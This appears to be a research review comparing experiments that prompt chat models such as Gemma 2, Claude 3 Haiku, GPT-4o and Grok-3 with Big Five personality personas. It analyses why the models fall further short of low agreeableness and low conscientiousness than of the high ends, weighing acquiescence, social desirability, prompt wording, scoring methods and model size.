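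When told to be low in conscientiousness, Gemma 2 never agreed with "Shirk my duties", and Claude 3 Haiku never disagreed with "Pay attention to details". Llama 3.2 missed "Am always prepared" in 61% of runs, and Mistral NeMo missed "Make a mess of things" in 31%. Gemini missed no items. It averaged 1.41 instead of 1 only because some of its answers scored 2, a milder failure than Gemma 2's.

Low openness was the hardest persona for every model except Gemini, which did worse on low agreeableness. The models missed statements about ability most often. Llama 3.2 missed "Am quick to understand things" 89% of the time, GPT-4o Mini 98% and Gemini 100%. Mistral NeMo and Claude 3 Haiku missed "Have a rich vocabulary" every time, and Gemma 2 always missed "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas".

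The survey probably explains part of this result. Its IPIP scale is called "Intellect/Imagination", but the prompt said "Openness to Experience". The ten statements cover vocabulary, ideas, imagination, reflection and speed of understanding, and none mentions art, tradition or trying new things. A person with low openness could dislike novelty and still have a large vocabulary, so a model that claims a large vocabulary may be playing the role reasonably. Serapio-García and colleagues described low openness with adjectives that included "unintelligent" and "unanalytical", and GPT-4o Mini's score fell to 1.10 with those adjectives.

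### Could acquiescence explain the misses?

For all five traits, the models missed by more when told to be low than when told to be high. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, might produce this if every scale had more ordinary statements than reverse-keyed ones. According to IPIP's key, four of the scales do, but the extraversion scale has equal numbers of each.

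The expected size of the effect for each trait also follows from the scoring key. Agreeableness has six ordinary statements and four reverse-keyed ones, so one extra point of agreement on every answer raises the score by 0.2. This increases the "low" shortfall by 0.2 and reduces the "high" shortfall by the same amount, so the difference between them grows by 0.4.

| Trait | Ordinary / reverse-keyed statements | Predicted difference per extra point of agreement | Observed difference |
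|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 5 / 5 | 0.0 | 0.23 |
| Agreeableness | 6 / 4 | 0.4 | 0.86 |
| Conscientiousness | 6 / 4 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| Openness | 7 / 3 | 0.8 | 1.24 |
| Neuroticism | 8 / 2 | 1.2 | 0.17 |

Neuroticism shows the smallest difference, but it would show the largest if the models were agreeing too much on every answer. To produce the 0.86 difference for agreeableness, they would have to agree 2.1 points too much on each answer, which would make the difference for neuroticism about 2.6. Answers already at 5 can't rise. If the personas are otherwise perfect, this limit halves all the predicted differences but doesn't change the order of the traits.

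"Insult people" is even stronger evidence against acquiescence. The statement is reverse-keyed, so a model that agreed too readily would have rated it 4 or 5 and scored as less agreeable, as prompted. Instead, the models rated it too low. Gemma 2 made the same error on "Shirk my duties". When prompted for low agreeableness, all six models did worst on reverse-keyed statements that they didn't endorse, although only four of the ten agreeableness statements are reverse-keyed.

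The models show some sign of acquiescence under the "high" prompts. Eight of the ten worst statements were ones the model should have disagreed with but didn't, whereas a random pick from the same scales would include about four. For example, when told to be highly agreeable, Llama 3.2 did not disagree with "Feel little concern for others" in 83% of runs. Frequent neutral answers could produce the same pattern. Either tendency increases the shortfall for high agreeableness and high conscientiousness, which makes the asymmetry smaller.

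The opposite habit, a tendency to disagree with everything, would explain "Insult people". This is worth checking because *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* found that five models, including a version of Gemma 2, leaned towards "no" in English. When the study turned a choice between two labels into a yes/no question, answers equivalent to the second label rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The texts were all legal documents, so the result may not apply to personality statements.

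A general tendency to disagree with statements, whatever their content, doesn't fit these results. When told to be low on a trait, Claude 3 Haiku failed to agree with "Insult people", but it also failed to disagree with "Pay attention to details" and "Have a rich vocabulary". Gemma 2 fits this explanation best, since its worst statements under "low" prompts were all ones it should have agreed with. But its score of 5.00 for high agreeableness required full agreement with all six ordinary statements in nearly every run, which a model with that tendency couldn't have managed.

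### Could social desirability explain them?

A tendency to give flattering answers explains the direction of both kinds of miss, because it leads a model to deny insulting people and to claim a good vocabulary. But direction alone is weak evidence for this tendency, since any miss under a low-agreeableness prompt makes the model look kinder, whatever the cause. A better test is whether models agree least with the most unflattering statements, whichever trait those statements measure.

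Okada and colleagues' desirability ratings, on a 1-to-9 scale, cover several of the missed statements, though not "Insult people". "Pay attention to details" scored 8.17 and "Have a rich vocabulary" 7.80, so a respondent who wants to look good has reason not to deny either. "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas" scored 2.63. These ratings also help explain why low openness was so hard even though statements about disliking poetry are almost neutral.

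The ratings predict the models' answers less well for neuroticism. "Often feel blue" scored 1.63, not far from the 1.03 for "Shirk my duties", but Gemma 2 agreed with the first in every run when told to be neurotic and never agreed with the second when told to be careless. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini also endorsed every unflattering statement about neuroticism. "Often feel blue" was the worst statement only for Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo, with miss rates of 51% and 19%.

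The results for low neuroticism also don't fit this explanation well. When told to be low in neuroticism, Llama 3.2, Mistral NeMo and Claude 3 Haiku missed "Worry about things" in 42% to 51% of runs. Worrying is rated undesirable (2.70), so both the instruction and a bias toward desirable answers should have led them to disagree with the item. They may have given neutral answers because even calm people worry sometimes, but the published miss rates don't separate neutral answers from agreement.

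A model's general susceptibility to this bias also doesn't predict its asymmetry. When Salecha and colleagues gave eight models ten personality statements at a time instead of one, without a persona, Claude 3 Haiku's scores moved towards the desirable ends by only 0.22 points on average, the second-smallest shift of the eight. GPT-4's moved by 0.71. Yet Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest asymmetry in Kao and Volkova's experiment. The two studies measure different things, since a model can have a very flattering profile that hardly changes when it is given more statements at a time.

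A narrower explanation fits the statements better. Some of these models seem willing to play someone who suffers, but not someone who wrongs others or lacks ability. "Insult people" and "Shirk my duties" describe bad conduct towards others, while "Often feel blue" describes only distress. The answers to the ability statements may have a simpler cause. "Have a rich vocabulary" is true of a chat model, so a model that dropped its persona and described itself would agree with it. Kao and Volkova's data can't distinguish flattering answers from accurate ones.

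## Why does the nine-level adjective experiment find little asymmetry in its strongest models?

Serapio-García and colleagues prompted twelve models with lists of adjectives, such as "extremely unkind" and "extremely selfish", instead of a trait label. Their strongest models came close to both ends of the scale. GPT-4o fell short by an average of 0.23 at the undesirable ends and 0.25 at the desirable ends. The mean asymmetry across all twelve models was 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the six models that Kao and Volkova prompted with labels. The more detailed prompts may explain some of this difference, but the two studies also used different questionnaires and ways of collecting answers, and shared only one model.

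The first preprint appeared in 2023, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study under a new title in 2025, according to *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge). The scores below come from the revised preprint and may differ from the journal's. They cover models from 2022 to 2024, the newest being the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### How the prompts work

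The 104 adjectives form 52 pairs, such as "unkind" and "kind". The researchers matched the pairs to the 30 narrower traits that the IPIP-NEO questionnaire measures, and a specialist in psychological testing added adjectives where the original list had gaps. The low-agreeableness adjectives include "distrustful", "dishonest", "stingy", "uncooperative" and "self-important", which correspond to the questionnaire's sections on trust, morality, altruism, cooperation and modesty. The persona therefore describes nearly everything the questionnaire then measures.

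Level 1 uses "extremely" before every low adjective, level 2 uses "very", level 3 uses the adjectives alone and level 4 uses "a bit". For the pair unkind and kind, level 5 is "neither unkind nor kind", and levels 6 to 9 go from "a bit kind" to "extremely kind".

Each prompt also contained one questionnaire item and one of 50 short biographies from a dataset of conversations. The table shows the parts of a level 1 prompt for conscientiousness in order, but doesn't repeat the "extremely" that precedes every adjective. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) later reused the method on other models in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* and printed this prompt without a biography.

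| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | For the following task, respond in a way that matches this description: |
| Biography | I swim often. I run track. I wear glasses all day. I take medication. |
| Persona | I'm extremely unsure, extremely messy (then, each with "extremely": irresponsible, lazy, undisciplined, impractical, extravagant, disorganized, negligent, careless) |
| Item | Evaluating the statement, I get chores done right away. |
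| Request | please rate how accurately this describes you on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Answer options | Five labelled numbers, from "very inaccurate" (1) to "very accurate" (5), with a neutral option in the middle (3) |

With five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies, each model played 2,250 personas and answered 300 items as each one, or 675,000 items. The researchers could directly access the probability of each answer only for Google's PaLM models. For the other families, software restricted the output to the five allowed numbers and picked the most likely one. Either way, a model couldn't refuse an item or add a comment.

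### Scores at the lowest and highest levels

The table gives the median score at level 1, then at level 9. We calculated the last three columns from those medians, as we did for Kao and Volkova's models. "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Shortfall, undesirable ends | Shortfall, desirable ends | Asymmetry |
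|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 2.37 / 4.12 | 2.01 / 4.28 | 1.62 / 3.66 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 1.50 / 4.55 | 1.73 / 4.70 | 1.37 / 4.07 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 1.40 / 4.78 | 1.59 / 4.72 | 1.37 / 4.30 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 1.23 / 4.69 | 1.12 / 5.00 | 1.15 / 4.77 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 1.80 / 3.89 | 1.96 / 3.56 | 2.97 / 3.50 | 1.09 | 1.51 | −0.42 |
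| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 1.68 / 4.12 | 1.47 / 4.41 | 1.70 / 4.28 | 0.62 | 0.72 | −0.10 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 1.37 / 4.41 | 1.13 / 4.55 | 1.45 / 4.46 | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.33 / 3.27 | 2.57 / 3.42 | 2.75 / 3.44 | 1.49 | 1.69 | −0.20 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 2.23 / 4.47 | 1.86 / 4.58 | 1.55 / 3.83 | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.62 / 4.29 | 1.73 / 4.33 | 1.84 / 3.74 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
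| GPT-4o mini | 1.31 / 4.41 | 1.37 / 4.33 | 1.52 / 4.33 | 0.45 | 0.59 | −0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 1.07 / 4.66 | 1.23 / 4.85 | 1.27 / 4.60 | 0.23 | 0.25 | −0.02 |

Six of the twelve models have a negative asymmetry, meaning they fell further short of the target when told to be agreeable than when told to be disagreeable. GPT-4o came closer to its target for low agreeableness than to any of the other five targets in the table. The clearest exception is Mixtral, whose asymmetry of 0.59 is larger than that of every model in Kao and Volkova's experiment except Claude 3 Haiku. But Mixtral still played a markedly disagreeable character, since its score of 2.23 for low agreeableness would be about 2.4 standard deviations below the human mean that Wang and colleagues found.

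These are medians over 50 biographies, and a median can stay the same even if a minority of personas fail. If 40 personas scored 1.0 and the other ten scored 4.0, the median would be 1.0 but the mean would be 1.6. Kao and Volkova reported means, so the use of different averages could explain some of the gap between the studies. The preprint plots the full distributions but doesn't tabulate the means.

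The averages for each trait are more surprising. The next table shows the mean shortfall over the twelve models at the low and high ends. The last column shows the corresponding difference in Kao and Volkova's data. A positive difference means the low end was harder to reach.

| Trait | Level 1 | Level 9 | Difference | Difference with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.30 | 0.57 | −0.27 | 0.23 |
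| Agreeableness | 0.66 | 0.70 | −0.04 | 0.86 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Neuroticism | 0.71 | 0.92 | −0.21 | 0.17 |
| Openness | 0.69 | 1.05 | −0.36 | 1.24 |

The low end was harder to reach for all five traits with labels, but the high end was harder for four of the five with adjectives. A rough split of Kao and Volkova's data attributes 0.47 points of extra shortfall to the low end and 0.30 to the undesirable end. The same calculation for the adjective experiment gives −0.10 and 0.10. Most of the difference between the two experiments therefore comes from how hard low scores are to reach in general, and a smaller part comes from how hard undesirable ones are to reach.

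The remaining asymmetry also comes from a different trait, neuroticism. Ten of the twelve models played a calm person better than an anxious one, as one would expect if models resist unattractive characters, but the effect is small. Agreeableness and conscientiousness, which produced all of the asymmetry in the label experiment, almost cancel out here.

### Does the asymmetry shrink as models grow?

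In the Flan-PaLM family, the asymmetry shrinks as the models get larger. It fell from 0.50 at 8B to 0.04 at 540B, while the mean shortfall at the undesirable ends fell from 1.24 at 8B to 0.72 at 62B and 0.19 at 540B. The improvement from 8B to 62B mostly reflects better role-playing in general, because the shortfall at the desirable ends halved too. The undesirable ends improved clearly faster only between 62B and 540B, when their shortfall fell by 73%, compared with 59% at the desirable ends.

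Factors other than size also helped. Flan-PaLMChilla has the same 62B parameters as the middle model, but its developers balanced model size against the amount of training data for a fixed computing budget. It did better than the ordinary 62B model at both high and low trait levels, and its asymmetry was slightly smaller.

Differences in how much room the models had to move don't explain the trend. On the BFI, with a biography but no trait adjectives, median agreeableness rose from 3.33 for the 8B model to 3.89 for the 540B model. The largest model therefore started furthest from the low end and still got closest to it. If those medians are treated as defaults, the 8B model covered 41% of the available distance down and 47% up, while the 540B model covered 92% down and 72% up. These shares are rough because the defaults come from one questionnaire and the prompted scores from another.

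The other families don't repeat the pattern. Llama 2-Chat has a negative asymmetry at all three sizes, so its larger models had no positive asymmetry to remove. Its smallest version fell short at both the high and low ends and barely responded on neuroticism, scoring 2.97 when told to be extremely calm and 3.50 when told to be extremely anxious. The 70B version's shortfalls were less than half as large at both ends.

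The asymmetry rose from −0.20 in Mistral 7B Instruct to 0.59 in Mixtral, a larger model from the same company, probably because Mistral 7B answered too erratically to show one. Its scores are compressed at both ends, about as much as if it had played its personas perfectly on a fifth of the items and answered the rest at random. Without a persona, its answers had Cronbach's alphas of 0.29 to 0.53 across the five traits, while Mixtral's were mostly above 0.9. Mistral 7B was an exception to the researchers' rule of testing personas only on reliable models. A model that answers more consistently can get closer to its targets and also show a preference that was previously hidden by noise.

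GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o both have an asymmetry close to zero, although GPT-4o's shortfalls are about half as large. The larger models therefore follow the prompts better in every family, but the effect of size on asymmetry varies by family, and a substantial asymmetry disappears only in Flan-PaLM. Flan-PaLM's developers tuned it on a collection of instruction-following tasks, so it is the family that least resembles a modern chat assistant.

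### Setting all five traits at once

In a second experiment, each persona had all five traits set to either "extremely low" or "extremely high". This gives 32 combinations, and pairing each with the 50 biographies produced 1,600 personas per model. Half of these are low on any given trait and half are high, so every score in this experiment is a median over 800 personas.

The preprint's table for the two Mistral models mistakenly repeats the scores of Llama 2-Chat 7B and 13B in every cell. The mean spans printed below them, 0.21 and 1.34, don't match those cells, which average 0.70 and 1.25. The printed spans are probably the true values for Mistral 7B and Mixtral, but the scores at each end are missing, so the table below leaves both models out. The missing scores should be recoverable from the raw questionnaire results in *Personality in LLMs*, a public data archive (Serapio-Garcia, Safdari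 and colleagues, 2023).

The spans below are averages over all five traits. We calculated GPT-4o mini's five-trait average, the shortfalls, and the one-trait averages that the preprint omits.

| Model | Mean span, one trait set | Mean span, five traits set | Shortfall, undesirable ends | Shortfall, desirable ends | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 2.01 | 0.62 | 1.91 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
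| Flan-PaLM 62B | 3.02 | 2.38 | 1.06 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 3.15 | 2.18 | 1.19 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 3.67 | 2.53 | 0.66 | 0.88 | −0.22 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 1.55 | 0.70 | 1.58 | 1.93 | −0.35 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 2.73 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 2.31 | −1.44 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 3.14 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.67 | −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.46 | 0.98 | 1.70 | 1.65 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.95 | 1.87 | 1.12 | 1.40 | −0.27 |
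| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 2.52 | 0.77 | 0.94 | −0.17 |

All the spans narrowed. GPT-4o's shrank by about a point, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's shrank by more than half. Serapio-García and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to size, arguing that a larger model can attend to more parts of a long description at once.

Some of the compression may instead come from contradictory personas. A quarter of them are extremely high on both agreeableness and neuroticism, so the same character is "extremely kind" and "extremely agreeable" but also "extremely angry" and "extremely irritable". Another quarter are high on both conscientiousness and neuroticism, and so both "self-disciplined" and "impulsive". Even a model that plays such a persona well would have to give less extreme answers on some items. Okada and colleagues' more realistic combinations avoided most of these contradictions.

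Under this strain, a model strongly biased towards pleasant answers should have scored closer to the desirable end of each trait. The strongest models leaned slightly the other way, and Llama 2-Chat 13B leaned much further. It scored 3.79 on neuroticism when told to be extremely calm, and 2.75 on conscientiousness when told to be extremely conscientious. The prompts set the other four traits high and low equally often, so their effects should have cancelled out if good and bad descriptions had equal influence. Unpleasant adjectives probably had more influence, so that a character described as dishonest or lazy also came out as anxious.

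Extraversion was the least affected trait. GPT-4o mini kept a span of 3.42 on it, but no more than 1.6 on any other trait. The mean spans therefore overstate these models' control over the three traits that define the asymmetry.

### GPT-4o mini in both experiments

GPT-4o mini is the only model that both studies tested. The table compares its scores after low and high prompts.

| Trait | Label | Adjectives |
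|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 1.15 / 4.93 | 1.05 / 4.64 |
| Agreeableness | 1.21 / 5.00 | 1.31 / 4.41 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.00 / 5.00 | 1.37 / 4.33 |
| Neuroticism | 1.18 / 4.98 | 1.52 / 4.33 |
| Openness | 2.00 / 4.76 | 1.10 / 3.38 |

Its asymmetry was 0.02 with labels and −0.14 with adjectives, so the label method doesn't create an asymmetry in every model. Mixtral showed an asymmetry even with adjectives. The two studies' results could therefore differ largely because they tested different models. Claude 3 Haiku accounts for half of Kao and Volkova's average, and Serapio-García and colleagues tested no Anthropic model.

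The method moved GPT-4o mini's scores inwards on average, although a longer and more emphatic description should have pushed them outwards. The mean shortfall grew from 0.08 to 0.45 at the undesirable ends and from 0.06 to 0.59 at the desirable ends. All five "high" scores fell, by between 0.29 and 1.38 points.

The largest fall was in high openness, to 3.38. Political caution would explain only about a fifth of the shortfall from 5. Ten of the IPIP-NEO's 60 openness items measure liberalism, and a chat model may avoid taking sides, but neutral answers to all ten would lower the score by only 0.33. They would also have kept the "low" score at 1.33 or above, and it was 1.10.

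A likelier reason for the general weakening is that the second experiment was harder. The biographies added unrelated details, a few of which clashed with the persona. One reads "People notice how organized I am", which makes it difficult to play someone extremely messy. The questionnaire also had six times as many items per trait, and the model answered each without seeing its other answers.

### Which differences could explain the result?

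The two set-ups differ in at least seven ways.

| | Kao and Volkova | Serapio-García and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Trait label | List of adjectives and a biography |
| Intensifier at the extremes | None | "Extremely" |
| Items per trait | 10 | 60 |
| Presentation | Whole survey in the prompt | One item per prompt |
| Repetition | Same prompt 100 times | 50 biographies, once each |
| Answer recorded | The answer given in each run | The most likely of five options |
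| Score reported | Mean | Median |

"You have Low Agreeableness" is closer to level 3 of the nine-level scale than to level 1. If a model took "low" and "high" to mean the least and most agreeable 5% of people, it would aim for about 2.7 and 5 on a 1-to-5 scale, based on Wang and colleagues' human scores. It would fall 1.7 points short of the low end and hardly at all short of the high end, even if it had no reluctance to be unpleasant. For conscientiousness, the shortfalls would be 1.6 and 0. The nine-level experiment removes this kind of asymmetry by using "extremely", which refers to the end of the scale in both directions.

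The explanation has two weaknesses. Most of Kao and Volkova's models scored well below 2.7 when told to be disagreeable, so they weren't portraying an ordinary disagreeable person. The explanation also predicts that a label would make high neuroticism harder to reach than low neuroticism, and Kao and Volkova found the opposite. The archived results may be enough to test it, because they should include levels 3 and 7, which use the adjectives without intensifiers. If the asymmetry is larger at those levels than at levels 1 and 9, intensifiers matter.

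The asymmetry may be small partly because the adjectives spell out the conduct. A model given only the label "low agreeableness" has to infer what that involves, and may produce something mild, such as reserved or blunt behavior. "Immoral", "dishonest" and "unkind" leave less room for a mild reading. The list also covers each section of the questionnaire, which a label can't do. This could explain why low openness stopped being especially hard, since the adjectives directly name a lack of intelligence. To isolate the effect of the adjectives, one could give them to Kao and Volkova's models without "extremely" or a biography, and keep the 50-item survey.

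The nine-level experiment gave its models one questionnaire item at a time. St John's College, Cambridge, says in its account of the study that earlier researchers skewed their results by giving a model the whole questionnaire at once, because each answer built on the ones before. In a persona experiment, giving all the items together could make answers more uniform, which may be how GPT-4o mini reached exactly 1.00 and 5.00 on conscientiousness. But it may also make answers more flattering, as it did for the models Salecha and colleagues tested without a persona.

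These two effects reinforce each other at the desirable ends of the traits and oppose each other at the undesirable ends. Presenting the whole survey should therefore widen the asymmetry. This fits the results for Gemma 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which both reached 5.00 on agreeableness and conscientiousness but stopped short of 1. Among the differences between the studies, this may be the most promising explanation, and researchers could test it simply by repeating the label experiment with one item per prompt.

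The nine-level experiment records each model's most likely answer, which hides any resistance too weak to change that answer. Suppose a model playing a cruel character gives a 60% probability to the answer that scores 1 and 40% to the one that scores 3. Recording the most likely answer always yields 1, while sampling yields 1.8 on average. But recording the most likely answer can't explain away the most consistent failures in the label experiment. Gemma 2 declined to agree with "Insult people" in all 100 runs, so its most likely answer would have been a miss too. Averaging the scores of the five options, weighted by their probabilities, would show how much resistance the method hides in other models.

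The size of the asymmetry depends partly on the number and wording of items. A refusal that moves one item from 1 to 3 adds 0.2 to the trait score on a ten-item scale, but only 0.03 on a 60-item scale. Most of Gemma 2's shortfall on low agreeableness came from one objectionable statement, and a longer questionnaire would have diluted it unless many other items were equally objectionable. Claude 3 Haiku's shortfall was spread over the whole scale, so a longer questionnaire wouldn't have reduced it much.

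Item wording might also explain why the high end was harder with adjectives. A slight tendency to disagree with isolated statements would lower the score on any scale with more ordinary items than reverse-keyed ones. Comparing the two kinds of item in the archived results would show whether it does.

The most informative new experiment would use Gemma 2 and Mixtral, since each showed a clear asymmetry under one method and neither has been tested under the other. Both have downloadable weights, so researchers can still run the original versions and read their answer probabilities. They could test all eight combinations of the two kinds of persona, the two questionnaires and the two ways of presenting items, and also try adding "extremely" to the label. If Gemma 2 still answered that it does not insult people after a prompt that called it extremely unkind, the wording of the persona would not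 be the cause.

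## Do the chat models of 2025 and 2026 still fall short, and do providers differ?

When a prompt gives only trait labels, chat models from 2025 still fall further short at the undesirable ends than at the desirable ones. When the prompt uses strongly worded adjectives, three recent models show no such asymmetry. Researchers have barely tested 2026 models at both ends, and the ranking of providers changes between experiments.

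### Four models with trait labels

In *Personalities at Play*, Samadi and Nixon (2026) gave personas to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok-3. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the others from 2025. Each persona was high or low on each of the five traits, which makes 32 profiles. The shortest prompt told the model that it was working in a team and listed its trait levels, such as "high extraversion, low agreeableness". A longer version added definitions of the traits, and the longest also listed six narrower facets of each. Each model completed the 44-item BFI five times for each combination of profile and prompt, or 480 times in total.

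The table shows the mean score over the three prompts, first after "low" and then after "high". We calculated these figures from the paper's most detailed table because the averages the paper gives elsewhere for each model don't quite match it.

| Model | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Shortfall, undesirable ends | Shortfall, desirable ends | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
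| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 / 4.83 | 1.33 / 4.93 | 1.01 / 4.89 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.86 / 4.44 | 1.77 / 4.89 | 1.73 / 4.56 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 1.97 / 4.64 | 1.96 / 4.74 | 1.44 / 4.52 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Grok-3 | 1.96 / 4.64 | 2.00 / 4.98 | 1.59 / 4.34 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

All four asymmetries are positive, and their mean of 0.35 is not far below the 0.46 for Kao and Volkova's older and cheaper models. Still, all four models did take on the prompted personality. An agreeableness score of 2.0 would put a person in roughly the bottom 0.3% of the people Wang and colleagues tested.

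The asymmetry again comes from agreeableness and conscientiousness. On neuroticism, the four models fell short by an average of 0.44 at the calm end and 0.42 at the anxious end. On extraversion, they missed the low end by 0.66 and the high end by only 0.14, even though the low end is almost neutral in desirability. This casts further doubt on the explanation that models are simply reluctant to be unpleasant.

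Grok-3's answers suggest one reason why low scores don't reach the bottom of the scale. With the shortest prompt, it averaged 2.00 on low agreeableness, with a standard deviation of 0.04 over 80 questionnaires. The simplest explanation is that it gave nearly every item the answer worth 2, which is "disagree" rather than "disagree strongly" for items that aren't reverse-scored. Yet it scored 4.97 when the label was "high conscientiousness". Grok-3 seems to have treated "low" as fairly low and, at least for conscientiousness, "high" as very high. That would explain the difference without any resistance to playing a bad character.

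The extraversion and openness scores need some caution because an extraversion item was probably included in the openness scale. Grok-3 scored 3.857 on extraversion in all five runs without a persona, which is 27 divided by 7, but the BFI has eight extraversion items. Its openness scores likewise fit a scale of eleven items instead of ten. This error would add about 0.2 to both openness shortfalls but would not affect the three traits in the table.

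### How much the default profile explains

Samadi and Nixon also measured each model with a prompt that gave the team role but no personality, so we can check whether a skewed default profile explains the asymmetry. The last two columns give the share of the available distance that the persona prompts covered, averaged over the three traits.

| Model | Default agreeableness / conscientiousness / neuroticism | Share covered, undesirable ends | Share covered, desirable ends |
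|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.71 / 4.98 / 1.10 | 93% | Not meaningful |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.31 / 4.33 / 2.20 | 78% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 3.91 / 4.07 / 2.75 | 71% | 71% |
| Grok-3 | 4.07 / 4.22 / 2.40 | 71% | 72% |

GPT-4o and Grok-3 have the largest asymmetries, but they covered the same share of the distance from their default scores to the end of the scale in both directions. Their defaults were closer to the desirable ends, so they had less room to move that way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered a larger share towards the undesirable ends. Gemini 2.5 Pro's default was too close to the desirable ends for this calculation to be meaningful. When told to be highly conscientious, it scored 4.93, slightly below its default of 4.98.

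The defaults come from only five runs per model, and Claude's 47% depends heavily on one small change in agreeableness, from 4.31 to 4.44. Even so, these four models show no particular resistance to the undesirable direction. Each behaves roughly as if it mixed some of its default profile into every character.

### Longer descriptions of the traits

Adding definitions and facets to the prompt did not, on average, bring the models closer to the undesirable ends of the traits. The mean shortfall there was 0.62 with the shortest prompt, 0.67 with definitions, and 0.68 with definitions and facets. Grok-3's shortfall fell from 0.95 to 0.81, but Claude's and Gemini's grew.

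Samadi and Nixon report a slightly larger effect size for the definition prompt (8.65) than for plain labels (7.94). Their measure, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between the high and low scores by the spread of the scores. Averaged over all traits and models, that difference was slightly smaller with the definition prompt (3.03 against 3.07), so the effect size rose because the answers were more uniform.

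This may be only weak evidence against the idea that models do better when the prompt describes the behavior, as the adjective lists do, because facet names mostly describe the high end of a trait. A model given "low agreeableness" and a list of facets such as trust and altruism still has to work out how a person without them would behave.

### Recent models with adjectives

Fitz and colleagues prompted five models with the "extremely" adjectives, one trait at a time and without the short biographies that Serapio-García and colleagues used, then gave them the 300-item IPIP-NEO. They report each result as the change from the model's default score divided by 4, the range of the scale. Multiplying by 4 and adding the default recovers the score.

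| Model | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Shortfall, undesirable ends | Shortfall, desirable ends | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 / 4.92 | 1.10 / 5.00 | 1.18 / 4.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.00 / 4.88 | 1.05 / 5.00 | 1.35 / 4.88 | 0.06 | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.23 / 4.72 | 1.27 / 4.80 | 1.85 / 4.67 | 0.28 | 0.44 | −0.17 |
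| Llama 3 70B | 1.33 / 4.97 | 1.02 / 5.00 | 1.20 / 4.80 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.47 / 4.78 | 1.28 / 4.88 | 1.32 / 3.80 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

The first three models date from December 2024 to April 2025, and none has a positive asymmetry. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick scored above 4 on agreeableness by default but reached the minimum of 1.00 when prompted. DeepSeek-V3's largest shortfall was on calmness, where it scored 1.85.

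The two Llama 3 models are older but allow a comparison of sizes. Most of the 8B model's asymmetry comes from falling short on high neuroticism. It covered 82% of the distance towards calm but only 45% towards anxious. Headroom can't explain this difference, because the model's default neuroticism score of 2.82 was near the middle of the scale and left about equal room in both directions.

Another persona combined low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism. These traits fit together into one unpleasant character, unlike many of the profiles that set all five traits independently. Llama 4 Maverick still came within 0.14 of the undesirable ends on average. Llama 3 8B's neuroticism rose to 4.33, so it could score higher than it did when the prompt set only that trait. GPT-4.1 did worse on conscientiousness, which fell only to 2.07 instead of 1.10. Fitz and colleagues report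 no matching persona with all three desirable levels, so these scores can't show whether undesirable levels are harder to reach.

GPT-4o shows how much the method matters. Serapio-García and colleagues set all five of its traits at once, as Samadi and Nixon did, but used adjectives and one questionnaire item per prompt instead of labels and the whole questionnaire. The model's shortfall at the undesirable ends was nearly the same in both studies, at 0.77 for Serapio-García and colleagues and 0.80 for Samadi and Nixon. At the desirable ends, it was 0.94 in the first study but only 0.35 in the second. The asymmetry therefore went from −0.17 to 0.45 because the model came closer to the desirable levels it was asked for. Some of the change may come from different versions of GPT-4o, or from the use of medians in one study and means in the other.

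### Numeric targets

Prompts can specify a trait level with a number, which is less ambiguous than a word like "low." Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, described people who score high on a trait and then told the model its own score, for example 20 out of 100. They tested Llama 3 8B, a 25B Mistral model and Microsoft's 14B Phi-4. In one experiment they varied a single trait from 0 to 90 in steps of ten and held the others at 50.

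The scores mostly followed the target numbers. With the simplest prompt, Phi-4's correlations between target and score ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 across the five traits and two questionnaires. Llama 3 8B followed the targets less reliably, and its correlation for openness was −0.24 on one questionnaire. Neuroticism was among the easier traits to control on Llama 3 8B and Phi-4, but among the harder ones on the Mistral model.

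However, scores can correlate highly with their targets and still fall short of them, and Cho and Cheong plot the scores at each target but tabulate only the correlations. Their targets also ranged from 0 to 90, so the two ends are not equally extreme.

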